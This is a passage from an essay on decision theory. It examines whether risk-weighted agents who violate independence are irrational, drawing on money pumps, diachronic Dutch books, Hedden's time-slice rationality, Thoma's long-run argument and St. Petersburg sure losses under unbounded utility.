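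Fallenstein expects exact ties of this kind to be rare. With three possible outcomes, we can represent every lottery as a point in a triangle, and the lotteries with any given expected utility lie on a single line across it. Two options chosen without regard to these lines are very unlikely to fall on the same one. In a game with stated odds, though, ties are easy to arrange. The player faces one whenever neither option includes the prize.

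Outside such games, an agent might calculate that two options are equally good for her main concern. Fallenstein argues that she shouldn't then turn to her lesser concerns. If the smallest difference in her chance of the prize outweighs any amount of other money, she should put her remaining effort into estimating that chance more accurately. In practice she would hardly ever act on the lesser concerns, and Fallenstein doubts that many people would endorse such preferences on reflection.

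## Whether a dominated sequence of choices shows irrationality

Someone who pays $100 for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize makes a single trade, so a critic can judge it by itself. The player in the two-stage game is harder to judge because none of her choices looks like a mistake at the time. Suppose again that a myopic player pays $10 to move the switch to Risky, survives the draw, and pays $100 to move it back to Safe.

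Her first payment buys a chance of $3,990 that she wouldn't otherwise have, so leaving the switch at Safe does not dominate paying. Her second payment gets her $2,890 for certain instead of a gamble between $3,990 and a loss of $10, and neither option dominates the other. But the two payments together leave her worse off in every state than if she had never touched the switch.

### The states a survivor can ignore

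If one plan gives a better result than another in every state, it still does so after some states are ruled out. The comparison therefore holds even though a survivor might object that it includes the state in which the draw ends the game, which she now knows did not occur. The player is $110 worse off in both of the states that are still possible, and she would have lost less in the one that was ruled out.

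The player who pays both fees will never be glad that she did, whereas someone who chooses a stochastically dominated option may be glad of it, because stochastic dominance can disappear when the agent learns something. For example, a coin toss that pays $1 on heads and $11 on tails stochastically dominates one that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, but anyone who chose the second will be glad if the coin lands heads.

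A better defence is that by the time she makes the second payment, she can no longer leave the switch alone, since the $10 is gone whatever she does. She gave up that option before the draw in favour of the Risky plan, but leaving the switch alone doesn't dominate that plan. So she never turned down an option that dominated the one she thought she was choosing.

### Briggs's two premises

Briggs states the challenge to Buchak's risk-weighted theory as an argument with two premises: the theory sometimes permits agents to choose dominated strategies, and choosing a dominated strategy is irrational. If both are true, the theory sometimes permits irrational choices.

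The risk-weighted formula never ranks a plan above one that dominates it, so a player who chose a whole plan at the start and carried it out would never make both payments. The theory permits both payments only when combined with a rule for choosing as time passes. A follower of Buchak who favours resolute choice can therefore reject the first premise. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, suspects that people who reason this way overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them. Someone who only intends to follow a plan can still decide otherwise, so she may not get the benefits of a real commitment.

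A follower who favours sophisticated choice has to reject the second premise and say, as Seidenfeld does, that paying to commit to Risky was rational because the player would not have played it without paying.

Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* replies to Briggs and Pettigrew, who both argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. She thinks their arguments fail, but grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. The one Briggs emphasises is that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions.

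The two-stage game shows how this could happen. Suppose that if the draw ends the game, the player gets whatever is in a sealed envelope. An expected-utility maximiser can choose between Safe and Risky without knowing what is in the envelope, because it adds the same amount to the value of both plans. The risk-weighted player has to find out first, because she plans Risky if the envelope is empty and Safe if it contains $3,000. Yet she gets the envelope only if her plan never takes effect. Most decisions leave a great deal unaffected, and she can't simply ignore all of it.

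This inconvenience doesn't depend on a seller or on any dispute about plans, but a theory of rational choice can be inconvenient and still be true.

### Judging one decision at a time

Briggs's second premise assumes that we can judge a strategy, and not just the choices that make it up, as rational or irrational. Some philosophers deny this. On time-slice rationality, a view that *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* takes from Brian Hedden, every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how an agent is at one time.

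Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, calls a sequence of actions tragic if at every point the agent prefers some other possible sequence to it. One of his examples is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20 he prefers to sign regardless of what he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right regardless of whether he signed. The two gifts cancel out, so at both ages he would rather give nothing than make both.

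Hedden compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The nobleman's younger and older selves take the place of the prisoners. Foresight doesn't help the younger self, because he wants to sign even if he is certain that his older self will cancel the effect. It would help the player with the switch, since she would refuse the first payment if she expected to make the second.

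According to Hedden, the best argument against preferences like these is that the agent is bound to do something he ought not to do. The nobleman ought to sign at 20 and ought to give to the right at 60, but ought not to do both. Gustafsson argues similarly that the player violates his Principle of Prospect Guidance whether she follows the Safe plan or the Risky plan. Hedden replies that "ought" applies only to an agent's options, not to sequences, and that her options at any time are the decisions she can make at that time.

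His reason is that what someone ought to do has to guide her, so it must depend on her own view of her situation. If a hiker seriously doubts that she can wade across a swollen creek, she isn't irrational to look for another crossing, even if she could in fact wade it. We should therefore evaluate her decisions rather than the act of wading across, because she can tell what she is able to decide but not whether she can get across. Similarly, the player can decide before the draw to play Risky later, but the value of that decision depends on whether she expects to carry it out.

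On this view, the myopic player may have made two rational decisions. She paid $10 because she expected to keep the switch at Risky, and she paid $100 because by then she preferred Safe. Her mistake was a false belief about what she would later choose, which might be unreasonable if she had evidence against it. The sophisticated player knows she would take Safe, and buying the commitment is the best decision open to her.

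This may seem too lenient. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate has an invitation to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, but he believes that if he accepts, he will never write it. Hedden thinks the professor ought to decline. If weakness of will is a failure of rationality, we can still criticise him for lacking control over his later self, but not for declining.

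A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on how many decisions the player made. If she had decided at the start to pay both fees, that would have been one decision with a certain loss, and Hedden could call it irrational. He can't if she makes two decisions, even if the draw takes only a second and she loses the same $110. Hedden accepts that we must consider what the agent was thinking. This won't satisfy a critic who objects to the waste itself.

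### Two people and one bookmaker

*Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen 1991) questioned arguments from sure losses over time by comparing them with losses that two people suffer together. Suppose Ann has credence 0.5 that tomorrow's cricket match will be cancelled, while Bob has credence 0.75. A bookmaker pays Ann 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the match is cancelled, and sells Bob an identical ticket for 75 cents. Ann and Bob lose 25 cents between them whatever happens. But neither is irrational, since they may have read different forecasts.

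One person can make the same two bets at different times. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani describes someone whose credence that the cricket will be cancelled rises from a half in the morning to three quarters by lunchtime. A bookmaker who knew this in advance could be certain of taking 25 cents from her. Mahtani points out that a bookmaker with such knowledge could take money from anyone who ever changed their mind, so we can't allow him that knowledge.

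Even if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent, the agent can lose money without being irrational, because some changes of mind are predictable. A woman who has just eaten eggs is certain that she did, but expects that in a year she will have forgotten and her credence that she ate eggs today will be one half. She would pay $1 today for a ticket that pays $1 if she had eggs, and sell it back in a year for 50 cents, losing 50 cents. The bookmaker knows no more about her breakfast than she does, and forgetting a breakfast isn't irrational.

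The fact that a person will bear the whole loss herself gives her a reason to take her later choices into account, but it doesn't show that either of the attitudes that led to the loss was wrong. One might object that it means she owes her later self more consistency than she owes to someone else. But Ann and Bob would also share their losses if they were married and had a joint bank account. They would then have a good reason to talk before betting, and perhaps to agree not to bet at all, but no reason to adopt the same credence if they had read different forecasts. The player has the same kind of reason to coordinate with her later self.

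A more important difference is that Ann and Bob can disagree because they know different things, whereas the player learns nothing relevant about Safe and Risky by surviving. Still, two people with the same evidence may differ in how much risk they are willing to take. If a bold wife pays $10 to move the switch to Risky and her cautious husband pays $100 to move it back, their household suffers the same loss as the player, yet neither of them is obviously irrational.

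The comparison fits the player badly for another reason. The wife and husband have different attitudes to risk, and the nobleman's two selves have different politics, but the player uses the same weights before and after the draw. If asked beforehand, she would have said that she preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, and a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. She had both of these conflicting preferences from the start, so a defender of time-slice rationality can't excuse them just by saying that they belong to different times.

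### When a loss over time is sure

The woman who forgets her breakfast violates a principle that Bas van Fraassen called Reflection. According to Reflection, your present credence in something, given that your later credence in it will be r, should also be r. Mahtani gives the example of Delia, who reasonably violates this principle. Delia has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and have credence 0.9, but she doesn't regard that as a reason to raise her credence now.

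A bookmaker can still offer her bets that each look fair at the time. Early in the evening, she pays 4p for a ticket that pays 20p if her credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.9 at 10 p.m. She also sells him, for 70p, a ticket that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy, but this sale is cancelled unless her credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9. If it is, he sells her a £1 ticket on the same claim for 90p.

| Bets | Her credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9 | It is something else |
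|---|---|---|
| Ticket on her own credence | +16p | −4p |
| Selling at 70p, buying at 90p | −20p | 0p |
| Total | −4p | −4p |

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, denies that this is a sure loss. The table includes only cases in which the bookmaker knows Delia's credence. Suppose it is 0.9 but he thinks it isn't, so he doesn't offer the last ticket. If kebabs are unhealthy, Delia keeps 16p from the first bet and 70p from the second, a gain of 86p. For Rescorla, bets guarantee a loss only if they lose money in every outcome that the agent considers possible at the start, and Delia should consider this one possible.

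He doesn't think all losses over time disappear in this way. Suppose someone gives a medical test a 50% chance of being positive, and has credence 0.6 that the patient has flu if it is. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, requires her credence in flu to be 0.6 after she learns the test was positive, but she is disposed to drop it to 0.4. A bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on flu for 60 cents and will buy it back later for 40 cents, with both sales cancelled if the test isn't positive. He also gets her to bet 10 cents at even odds that it will be positive. If it is, she loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 cents on the bet, and if it isn't, she loses the 10 cents she bet. She is 10 cents down either way, even if she and the bookmaker both misread the result.

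Rescorla proves that people who follow Conditionalization, and whose credences obey the laws of probability, are safe from losses of this kind whether or not they satisfy Reflection. He leaves open whether this is a good argument for Conditionalization.

Mahtani also wants to clear Delia, but does so by requiring the bets to lose money however we interpret the non-logical words in them. Delia's bets don't meet this requirement, because she might win if "credence" meant something else. Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. Briggs's earlier "suppositional test", discussed in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, requires the bets to lose money even in certain situations where the agent wouldn't accept them. Rescorla agrees with Mahtani that this test gives the wrong answer if Delia will know her own credence at 10 p.m.

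His own explanation does not work well for a similar case. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone certain to know her own credences perfectly might face a sure loss if she violated Reflection, and replies that nobody is like that. But it is hard to see why perfect self-knowledge should make it irrational to distrust one's drunken self. Christensen's comparison better explains why such distrust is rational, because Delia treats her later self as she would treat any other drunk.

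Rescorla's standard, which counts only the states an agent considers possible, also affects whether the myopic player faces a sure loss. If she thinks the seller might not return with his second offer, she considers it possible that she will keep the switch at Risky and end up with $3,990, so the loss isn't sure from her point of view. Buying a commitment doesn't depend on a later offer, and it leaves her $10 worse off than the free Risky plan in every state she considers possible. But she is certain that she wouldn't carry out that plan. Compared with what she would have done without the commitment, she loses in some states and gains in another. Rescorla's standard doesn't determine which of these comparisons to use.

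### Three buyers of the same commitment

Suppose three people each pay $10 before the draw to commit to Risky. Each ends up $10 worse off in every state than if they had played Risky for free.

The first is a woman who knows that if she decides to play Risky, she will follow through without help. She could have made that decision without paying anything. Her purchase is irrational on anyone's view, including Hedden's, because a single decision available to her at the time would have been better however chance turned out.

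The second is a man who satisfies independence throughout but knows that surviving will make him cautious enough to take Safe. Like the nobleman, he is unlucky in how his preferences will change. We may wish he had more control over his later choices, but his loss is no evidence against any preference he has at either time.

The third is the risk-weighted player. Her loss is evidence that her preferences violate independence, although asking her two questions before the draw would have shown the same thing. The $10 loss alone doesn't show that the violation is a fault, because the man whose caution grows loses the same amount without any fault.

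Hedden sketches how such an argument might go against cyclic preferences. If a preference is justified only when there is more reason to want one thing than another, and "more reason than" is transitive, then the preferences in a cycle can't all be justified. This argument uses no sequence of trades. A similar argument against the player would have to show that there can't be good reasons for both of her preferences. Fallenstein's objection, that she values a lottery at 2,802 when she is certain to value it at 2,880 a moment later, is a candidate. But Buchak thinks the value of a chance depends on what else might happen, and a critic has to refute that claim directly to show that the player is irrational.

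## Whether such losses occur without a bookie

Nearly every example so far has involved a trade with another person. The seller who moves the player's switch bases his fees on her preferences, and few people meet a seller like that. Her inconsistency would matter more in practice if she could lose money in the same way in ordinary circumstances.

### An expedition before a storm

Suppose the player leads an expedition that collects minerals to sell. She cares only about money, values lotteries by the same risk-weighted rule as before, and is a myopic chooser. An approaching storm has a 75% chance of closing the area for the season, in which case she earns nothing. If the storm misses, she can take the valley route to minerals worth $3,000 for certain, or the ridge route, which gives her an 80% chance of minerals worth $4,000 and otherwise nothing. She already has everything she needs for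 the valley route, but the ridge route requires $10 worth of rope, which she must buy before the storm.

At this point she prefers the ridge, so she buys the rope, wades across the river and camps below the ridge. The storm misses. Now she would rather have the certain $3,000, but the river is too high to wade and the ferry costs $100. She takes the ferry and ends up $110 worse off than if she had stayed in the valley. If the storm had closed the area, she would have been $10 worse off. Her losses match those of the player who pays for both switches, although the shop and the ferry charge everyone the same prices and nobody has asked what she prefers.

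Several things have to come together for this to happen:

- She must pay something for the ridge plan before the storm, within the limit of $11.25 that applied to the seller's first fee.
- Returning must cost less than $120, the limit on the seller's second fee.
- She must start out equipped for the route she will end up taking.
- She must fail to foresee that she will want to return.
- The storm must tell her nothing new about the ridge. If it leaves ice there, she may have a good reason to turn back.

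A seller can choose prices just below her limits, but prices set for other reasons will often be above them. Suppose the rope is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $100, and the ferry anything from $0 to $1,000. The chance that both prices fall within her limits is 0.1125 × 0.12, or about 1.4%. These ranges are invented, but with realistic ones the two chances would still have to be multiplied.

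The last condition makes real cases hard to identify. Expeditions often buy equipment and then turn back, but in between they usually learn something about the weather, the route or their own strength. An observer who sees only the rope and the ferry ticket can't tell whether the leader violated independence or responded sensibly to new information.

A leader with foresight wouldn't buy the rope, but she might pay to commit herself to the ridge. She suffers a sure loss only if committing costs more than staying free to change plans, which it seldom does. Airlines and hotels, for example, usually charge less for a booking that the customer can't cancel. At prices like these, she would get the commitment she wants and save money.

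### Bets that people can decline

Some defenders of Dutch-book arguments think we don't need to search for such cases, because every decision under uncertainty is a bet. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introductory post on LessWrong, develops this idea after conceding that the usual story is unrealistic, since the bets have no expected gain and take some effort to arrange, and real people can always decline them. The post therefore imagines a bookmaker who charges no commission, pays out in utility, and makes the agent choose exactly one of several sets of bets.

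The expedition leader is in a similar position. She can refuse to buy rope, but the storm may still come, and she can't avoid having a plan, because staying in the valley is a plan with its own chances. The post suggests that the further an agent departs from the laws of probability in handling her beliefs, the more often she will lose to this imaginary bookmaker. But it presents this as a promising way to rebuild the argument and leaves the details to its readers.

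An agent who is forced to choose is not necessarily forced to take a certain loss. Suppose someone will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and will sell one for no less than 60 cents. She has the same two limits for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. If she buys both tickets, she pays at most 80 cents and collects $1. If she sells both, she receives at least $1.20 and pays out $1. No bookmaker can make her lose in both kinds of weather, because she declines every price between 40 and 60 cents. One reader of the post points out that if agents may set different buying and selling prices, Dutch-book reasoning supports weaker rules than the laws of probability.

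Refusing to buy can also be a mistake. If a shop sells both tickets at 45 cents each and she considers them one at a time, she will refuse both and miss a certain gain of 10 cents. Low prices are enough to cause this loss, even without a clever opponent. She can avoid it by noticing that the two tickets together are worth a dollar.

The argument about declining became more heated in the comments on another LessWrong post, Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009). One commenter said that the people who gave Allais's answers in experiments had lost nothing, because no one had offered them any trades. He thought that preferring B to A doesn't commit anyone to trade A for B whenever a stranger asks. Another wrote that to prove people are money pumps, you would have to take a random sample of people and actually pump money out of them.

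Their opponent replied that it is hard to see what a preference for B means if the person wouldn't accept B in exchange for A. As evidence that people do lose money, he cited Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, which he said describes experiments on gamblers in Las Vegas. In the scheme he had in mind, someone sells a person gamble A for $5, swaps it for gamble B, buys B back for $4 and starts again.

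That scheme works on a person who will pay more for A than she would ask for B, yet would give up A to get B. Her valuations form a cycle. The player in the two-stage game, however, ranks all lotteries consistently at any one time and changes her choice only after the draw. The gamblers also had an experimenter offering them the right trades in the right order. So the evidence he cites shows only that people with some inconsistencies will lose money to someone who looks for those inconsistencies, and his side of the dispute needs more than that. The expedition shows that a loss can occur without such an opponent, but how often people lose money in this way is an empirical question that an invented example can't answer.

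Armendt thinks the demand for real bookmakers misunderstands their role in the argument. He grants that there are no cunning bettors of the kind Ramsey described, and treats the betting scenario as a dramatisation. People who violate the laws of probability won't necessarily suffer for it, but he thinks they are guilty of divided-mind inconsistency, which the sure loss displays vividly. He even allows that someone might be so well rewarded for being inconsistent that it would be rational to stay that way. Her judgements would still be flawed, so finding that few inconsistent people go broke wouldn't refute the argument.

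This is a good defence of the argument about beliefs, but it helps a critic of the expedition leader less. On this view, the critic no longer needs to show that storms and ferries exploit her, but he must identify something she values in two ways at once. She compares two lotteries before the storm and two different ones after it, and she gives each of the four a single value. Someone who valued a 20% chance of $4,000 differently when it came in two stages would have the fault that Armendt describes. Armendt treats changes of mind as a separate kind of inconsistency, which belongs with arguments about losses over time.

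### Ten dives to a wreck

A series of choices can turn out much worse than the expedition without producing a sure loss. Suppose a diver can bring up one chest of gold from a wreck on each dive, with a 10% chance of dying every time. She knows the risk, and she learns nothing about the next dive from surviving the last. Each time she returns, she considers only the next dive, finds a 10% risk acceptable for another chest, and goes down again. Her chance of surviving ten dives is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so she has accepted a 65% chance of death. At the start, she would have refused a contract for ten dives.

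| How chance turns out | Probability | Stays ashore | Dives once | Dives ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first dive would kill her | 10% | Alive, no gold | Dead | Dead |
| A later dive would kill her | 55% | Alive, no gold | Alive, one chest | Dead |
| She would survive all ten | 35% | Alive, no gold | Alive, one chest | Alive, ten chests |

No other plan gives the diver any chance of ten chests, so none dominates diving ten times, either statewise or stochastically. She runs a total risk that she would have rejected at the start, but she doesn't follow a dominated plan. The expedition leader does, and it costs her at most $110. A dominance argument can count against the leader but not the diver because it depends on whether another plan would have been better in every state, however serious the harm in some of them.

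We can still criticise the diver for violating independence. Give death a utility of 0, and let u(k) be the utility of being alive with k chests. An expected-utility maximiser who would accept each dive even if it were her last must have 0.9 × u(k+1) > u(k) at every step. Combining the ten inequalities gives:

0.9¹⁰ × u(10) > u(0)

She would therefore also accept the contract for ten dives. Accepting a 65% chance of death is consistent with expected utility theory if the gold is worth that much to her. But she would violate the theory if she accepted every dive and rejected the contract, unless her preferences changed along the way.

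This becomes a sure loss only if we add a payment. If the diver foresees that she will keep going down, she may pay someone $10 to take her boat away, although she could have stayed ashore for nothing. If there is no such payment, her chance of death can reach 65% without her ever choosing a dominated plan.

The player with r(p) = (p + p²)/2 would behave differently. Suppose that death has a utility of 0 for her too, that each new chest multiplies the utility of being alive by 1.16, and that she can make at most ten dives. At the start, she values ten dives at r(0.349) × 1.16¹⁰, or 1.037 times the value of staying ashore, so she plans to make all ten. After one dive, the remaining nine are worth 1.022 times as much as stopping, and after two dives, the remaining eight are worth 1.009 times as much. After three dives, she stops, because the remaining seven are worth 0.999 times as much as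 stopping and any smaller number is worth less.

She has then run a 27% risk of death for three chests. At the start, she valued a plan of exactly three dives at 0.984 times the value of staying ashore, so she too has followed a plan she would have rejected. The plan isn't dominated either, since staying ashore would never have brought her three chests, and diving more often would have killed her in some states where she survives three dives.

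### A lifetime of small gambles

Another argument for expected utility involves neither a bookmaker nor a sure loss. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that risk-weighted utility is not a true alternative to expected utility once we take into account how many risky choices people face. She starts with Samuelson's report of a lunch at which he offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss.

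Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser can't have these preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. The diver's preferences are roughly the reverse, since she accepts each gamble and refuses the series. A risk-weighted agent can refuse the single bet and accept the series. With utility equal to dollars and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25. Two together are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9.40, and a hundred are worth about $4,005, so the agent refuses one or two bets and accepts three or more.

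Armstrong's 2009 post proves a general result of this kind without the independence axiom. The agent has a fixed utility function but may also care about how widely the possible results are spread, which Armstrong measures by the standard deviation. He makes two assumptions about her preferences:

- A lottery with a narrow enough spread is nearly as good as its average. For any fraction ε, however small, there is some δ such that any lottery with a positive average utility μ and a standard deviation below δμ is better than a certain (1−ε)μ.
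- The agent doesn't love risk. No lottery with a positive average μ is better than getting μ for certain.

Suppose that she will receive n offers of independent lotteries, each with the same average utility β above zero and a standard deviation below some fixed K. The share of them that she must accept approaches 100% as n grows.

The proof works because the spread of a sum grows more slowly than its average. If she accepts all n lotteries, their total has an average of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. The ratio of spread to average is then less than K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Once this ratio falls below δ, the first assumption implies that she prefers the total to getting (1−ε)nβ for certain. If she refused more than a fraction ε of the offers, her average would be at most (1−ε)nβ, and by the second assumption she would like the result no better than getting that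 amount for certain. She would therefore prefer to accept them all, so she can't refuse more than that fraction. Armstrong extends the result to lotteries with different averages, provided those averages all exceed some fixed positive amount.

The same thing happens when the player has survived the draw and must choose between Safe and Risky. One Risky gamble wins $3,200 on average, but because she is cautious she values it at $320 less, which is below the $3,000 for Safe. Five independent Risky gambles win $16,000 on average, and she values them together at only about $951 less. That makes them worth about $15,049 to her, more than the $15,000 for taking Safe five times. So if she evaluates five such choices together, she prefers Risky both before and after the draw, and a seller can no longer charge her for changing her mind.

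But an agent may not evaluate the bets together. A sophisticated chooser who will be offered Samuelson's bet on a hundred consecutive days works backwards from the last day. He would refuse the bet then, so on the day before he is in effect considering a single bet and refuses that too, and so on back to the first day. He gains nothing, although he would have paid up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to accept every bet. Refusing them all without paying to do so isn't a sure loss, because the hundred bets would occasionally have lost money overall, but he misses an almost certain gain. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* adds that this reasoning needs a known last day. A sophisticated chooser who always thinks many more offers are likely to follow can accept the bets.

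Thoma mostly assumes that the agent is resolute, since several critics of expected utility favour resolute choice. She then considers how many choices the agent should include in a plan. Suppose a commuter decides each morning whether to cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or to take a train that may arrive early or late. If the utilities match Samuelson's bet and r(p) = p², the commuter will cycle when planning two days at a time but take the train when planning three at a time, even though the daily options are the same.

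The philosopher James Joyce holds that a decision based on a simplified problem is rational only if the agent can expect to make the same decision after considering everything relevant. Applying this to plans, Thoma concludes that a resolute agent should decide as she would if she considered all the choices in her life. For small stakes, she will then choose roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Followers of Buchak could let people choose how far ahead to look, but Thoma objects that the same function r would then fit almost any behaviour, and would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

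This argument requires more of the agent than avoiding a bookmaker does, because she has to be willing to take a gamble as part of a good series even if she dislikes it on its own. Someone can resist the argument by rejecting resolute choice, or by holding that a rational person may decide about today's journey without considering the rest of her life.

### A single risk of ruin

Neither Armstrong's result nor Thoma's argument determines what the diver should do, because a long series of bets becomes safer relative to its average only if a loss on one bet does not affect the others. The standard deviation is three times the average gain for one of Samuelson's bets and 0.3 times the average for a hundred. For the diver, if death has utility 0, the standard deviation is a third of the average for one dive and about 1.4 times the average for ten. Repetition makes her position riskier because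 if she dies on one dive, she loses every chest she has collected and every dive she would have made later.

Even a risk that leaves the agent alive can be too large for her other gambles to offset. If the stakes after the draw are multiplied by a thousand, she chooses between a certain $3 million and an 80% chance of $4 million. The gamble's average payoff is $200,000 higher, but her caution takes 320,000 off its value. If she will also take a hundred Risky gambles at the ordinary stakes, the extra discount for choosing the large gamble falls only to about 318,600. She still prefers the certain $3 million, even if she makes a resolute plan covering all 101 choices.

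Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that if one option has a higher average value than another, an agent whose risk function r is continuous will prefer it if she faces enough other risky choices afterwards. This supports Thoma's guess that the choices needn't be repetitions of the same gamble. But for any given number of later choices, a risk-averse agent will remain cautious if the stakes are high enough. She may also remain cautious when few choices are left in her life. And a generally risk-averse agent will prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average value, however often she faces the choice.

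Thoma limits her conclusion to small-stakes decisions, but thinks the two theories' agreement about them is enough to make risk-weighted utility uninteresting as an alternative. Wilkinson disagrees, because the remaining cases include some of the most important decisions anyone makes, such as Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons against Japan. If the theories disagree about a decision like that, the difference between them matters, even if they agree about train journeys.

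Armstrong accepted a similar limit on his own argument the same year. *In conclusion* (Armstrong, 2009) recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions, partly because it is difficult to use two decision theories and keep checking which one applies. But he thinks neither money pumps nor long series of gambles constrain what someone does about a rare, extreme event. His examples include a stranger who promises an astronomical reward but will almost certainly not deliver it, and the risk to humanity from a rogue artificial intelligence.

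He also considers the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on that last risk. By his estimate, the expected utility of its budget grew much faster than the budget itself, so maximising expected utility would have meant spending all its income on lottery tickets with very large jackpots. He was glad it didn't do this. For such rare events, he prefers a rule that penalises an enormous spread of results and gradually turns into expected utility as the events become more common. His rough test for when to make the change is whether a person can still avoid money pumps just by looking out for them.

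## Sure losses for expected-utility maximisers

Enormous, unlikely rewards cause another problem for expected utility theory. If an agent's utility for money has no upper limit, she can maximise expected utility and still lose money whatever happens. Defenders of the theory raise this same objection against agents who don't maximise expected utility.

### Two St. Petersburg tickets

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n tosses. The player has a 50% chance of $2, a 25% chance of $4, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1/2ⁿ × $2ⁿ = $1 to the expected payoff, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected payoff is infinite. An expected-utility maximiser for whom every extra dollar adds the same utility therefore values a ticket for the game more than any fixed sum.

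Suppose she holds ticket A, and a seller holds ticket B for a separate game with another coin. She wouldn't pay to exchange them, because they offer the same chances. Then she learns that A has won $16, and the seller offers her B in exchange for A and $1. She accepts, because she values B at more than $17. She would accept even if A had won $1,048,576. So whatever A wins, she ends up with B minus $1, a gamble that A stochastically dominated before anyone tossed a coin.

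This isn't yet a sure loss, because she gains from the swap one time in three, when B wins more than A. If A wins $2 and B wins $8, for example, the swap leaves her $5 better off.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a sure loss that results from the same preferences. Lin holds A, and someone in another town offers her B and $100 for it. The trip costs $50, so trading would leave her with B plus $50, which she prefers to A. When she arrives, she learns that B has won only $16. She values A at more than the $116 she would now get for it, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever B had won, so in every state she ends up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

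If Lin had predicted this, she would have stayed at home. But in another version, the trader is coming to see her, and foresight doesn't help. He will tell her what A has won and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She foresees that she will accept, whatever A has won, and end up with B minus $100. She would rather have A minus $50, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. She could have kept A for free by meeting him and refusing to trade. She loses in the same way as the player who pays for a commitment to Risky.

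### A change of mind that Lin can predict

Lin seems to have a better reason to change her mind than the player in the two-stage game, because she learns exactly what a ticket has won. But she knows beforehand that every possible answer will change her preference in the same direction, just as the risk-weighted player can be certain that she is about to value a lottery more highly.

Russell and Isaacs illustrate the oddity with an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Suppose a friend who shares your beliefs and utilities learns something more, and can tell you what to do but not what he has learned. Surely you should follow his advice. If Lin has such a friend and he sees what A has won, he will advise her to pay $1 to swap it for B, whatever the result. But until she sees the result herself, she would rather keep A.

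Independence doesn't rule this out. It concerns mixtures of two lotteries, and applying it repeatedly extends it to any finite number, but a St. Petersburg ticket has infinitely many possible prizes. Russell and Isaacs therefore consider a stronger axiom, Countable Independence. It compares two infinite lists of lotteries, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, each mixed using the same probabilities. If every Y is at least as good as the corresponding X, the mixture of Ys must be at least as good as the mixture of Xs, and strictly better if some Y with positive probability is strictly better than its counterpart.

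Lin violates this axiom. Ticket A is a mixture of its prizes, and ticket B is a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Since she prefers B to each of A's prizes, the axiom requires her to prefer B to A. By the same reasoning, it also requires her to prefer A to B.

Russell and Isaacs conclude that anyone who accepts independence because violating it leads to dominated plans should accept Countable Independence for the same reason. Someone can reject both arguments by adopting time-slice rationality, but that helps the risk-weighted player as much as it helps Lin. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne claimed in 2004 that in infinite cases a rational agent need not avoid dominated options. One of their reasons was that with infinitely many options, each may be dominated by another, so the agent can't avoid choosing a dominated one. That reason doesn't apply to Lin, because nothing dominates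 staying at home.

### Limiting how good things can get

The usual remedy is to require bounded utility. Suppose the agent values dollars equally up to $1,048,576 (2²⁰) and gives no value to money beyond that. The first 20 prizes still contribute $1 each to the value of a ticket, but all the larger ones together contribute only $1 more, so she values a ticket at $21. She will pay $1 to swap A for B if A has won $16 or less, and will keep A if it has won $32 or more. Learning the result of either game is therefore no longer certain to change her preference. She would also go through with the trade that Lin abandoned, since B and $100 are worth more than $21 whatever B has won.

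A defender of expected utility can add that Lin was never a good example of the theory, because she violates continuity by preferring any chance of a St. Petersburg ticket, however small, to a sure $2. But Russell and Isaacs don't think rationality requires continuity, and they show that an agent can violate it without having Lin's problem. Their example is Maggie, who finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and the park better than staying at home. With only those three outcomes, she can't construct anything like a St. Petersburg ticket.

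Countable Independence rules out an endless sequence of lotteries, each at least twice as good as the one before it. One lottery is at least twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with some fixed baseline otherwise, is at least as good as getting the other for certain. Russell and Isaacs show that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when they satisfy ordinary independence and allow no such sequence. They can then represent the preferences by an ordered list of bounded utility functions, where each function matters only when the lotteries being compared tie on all earlier ones.

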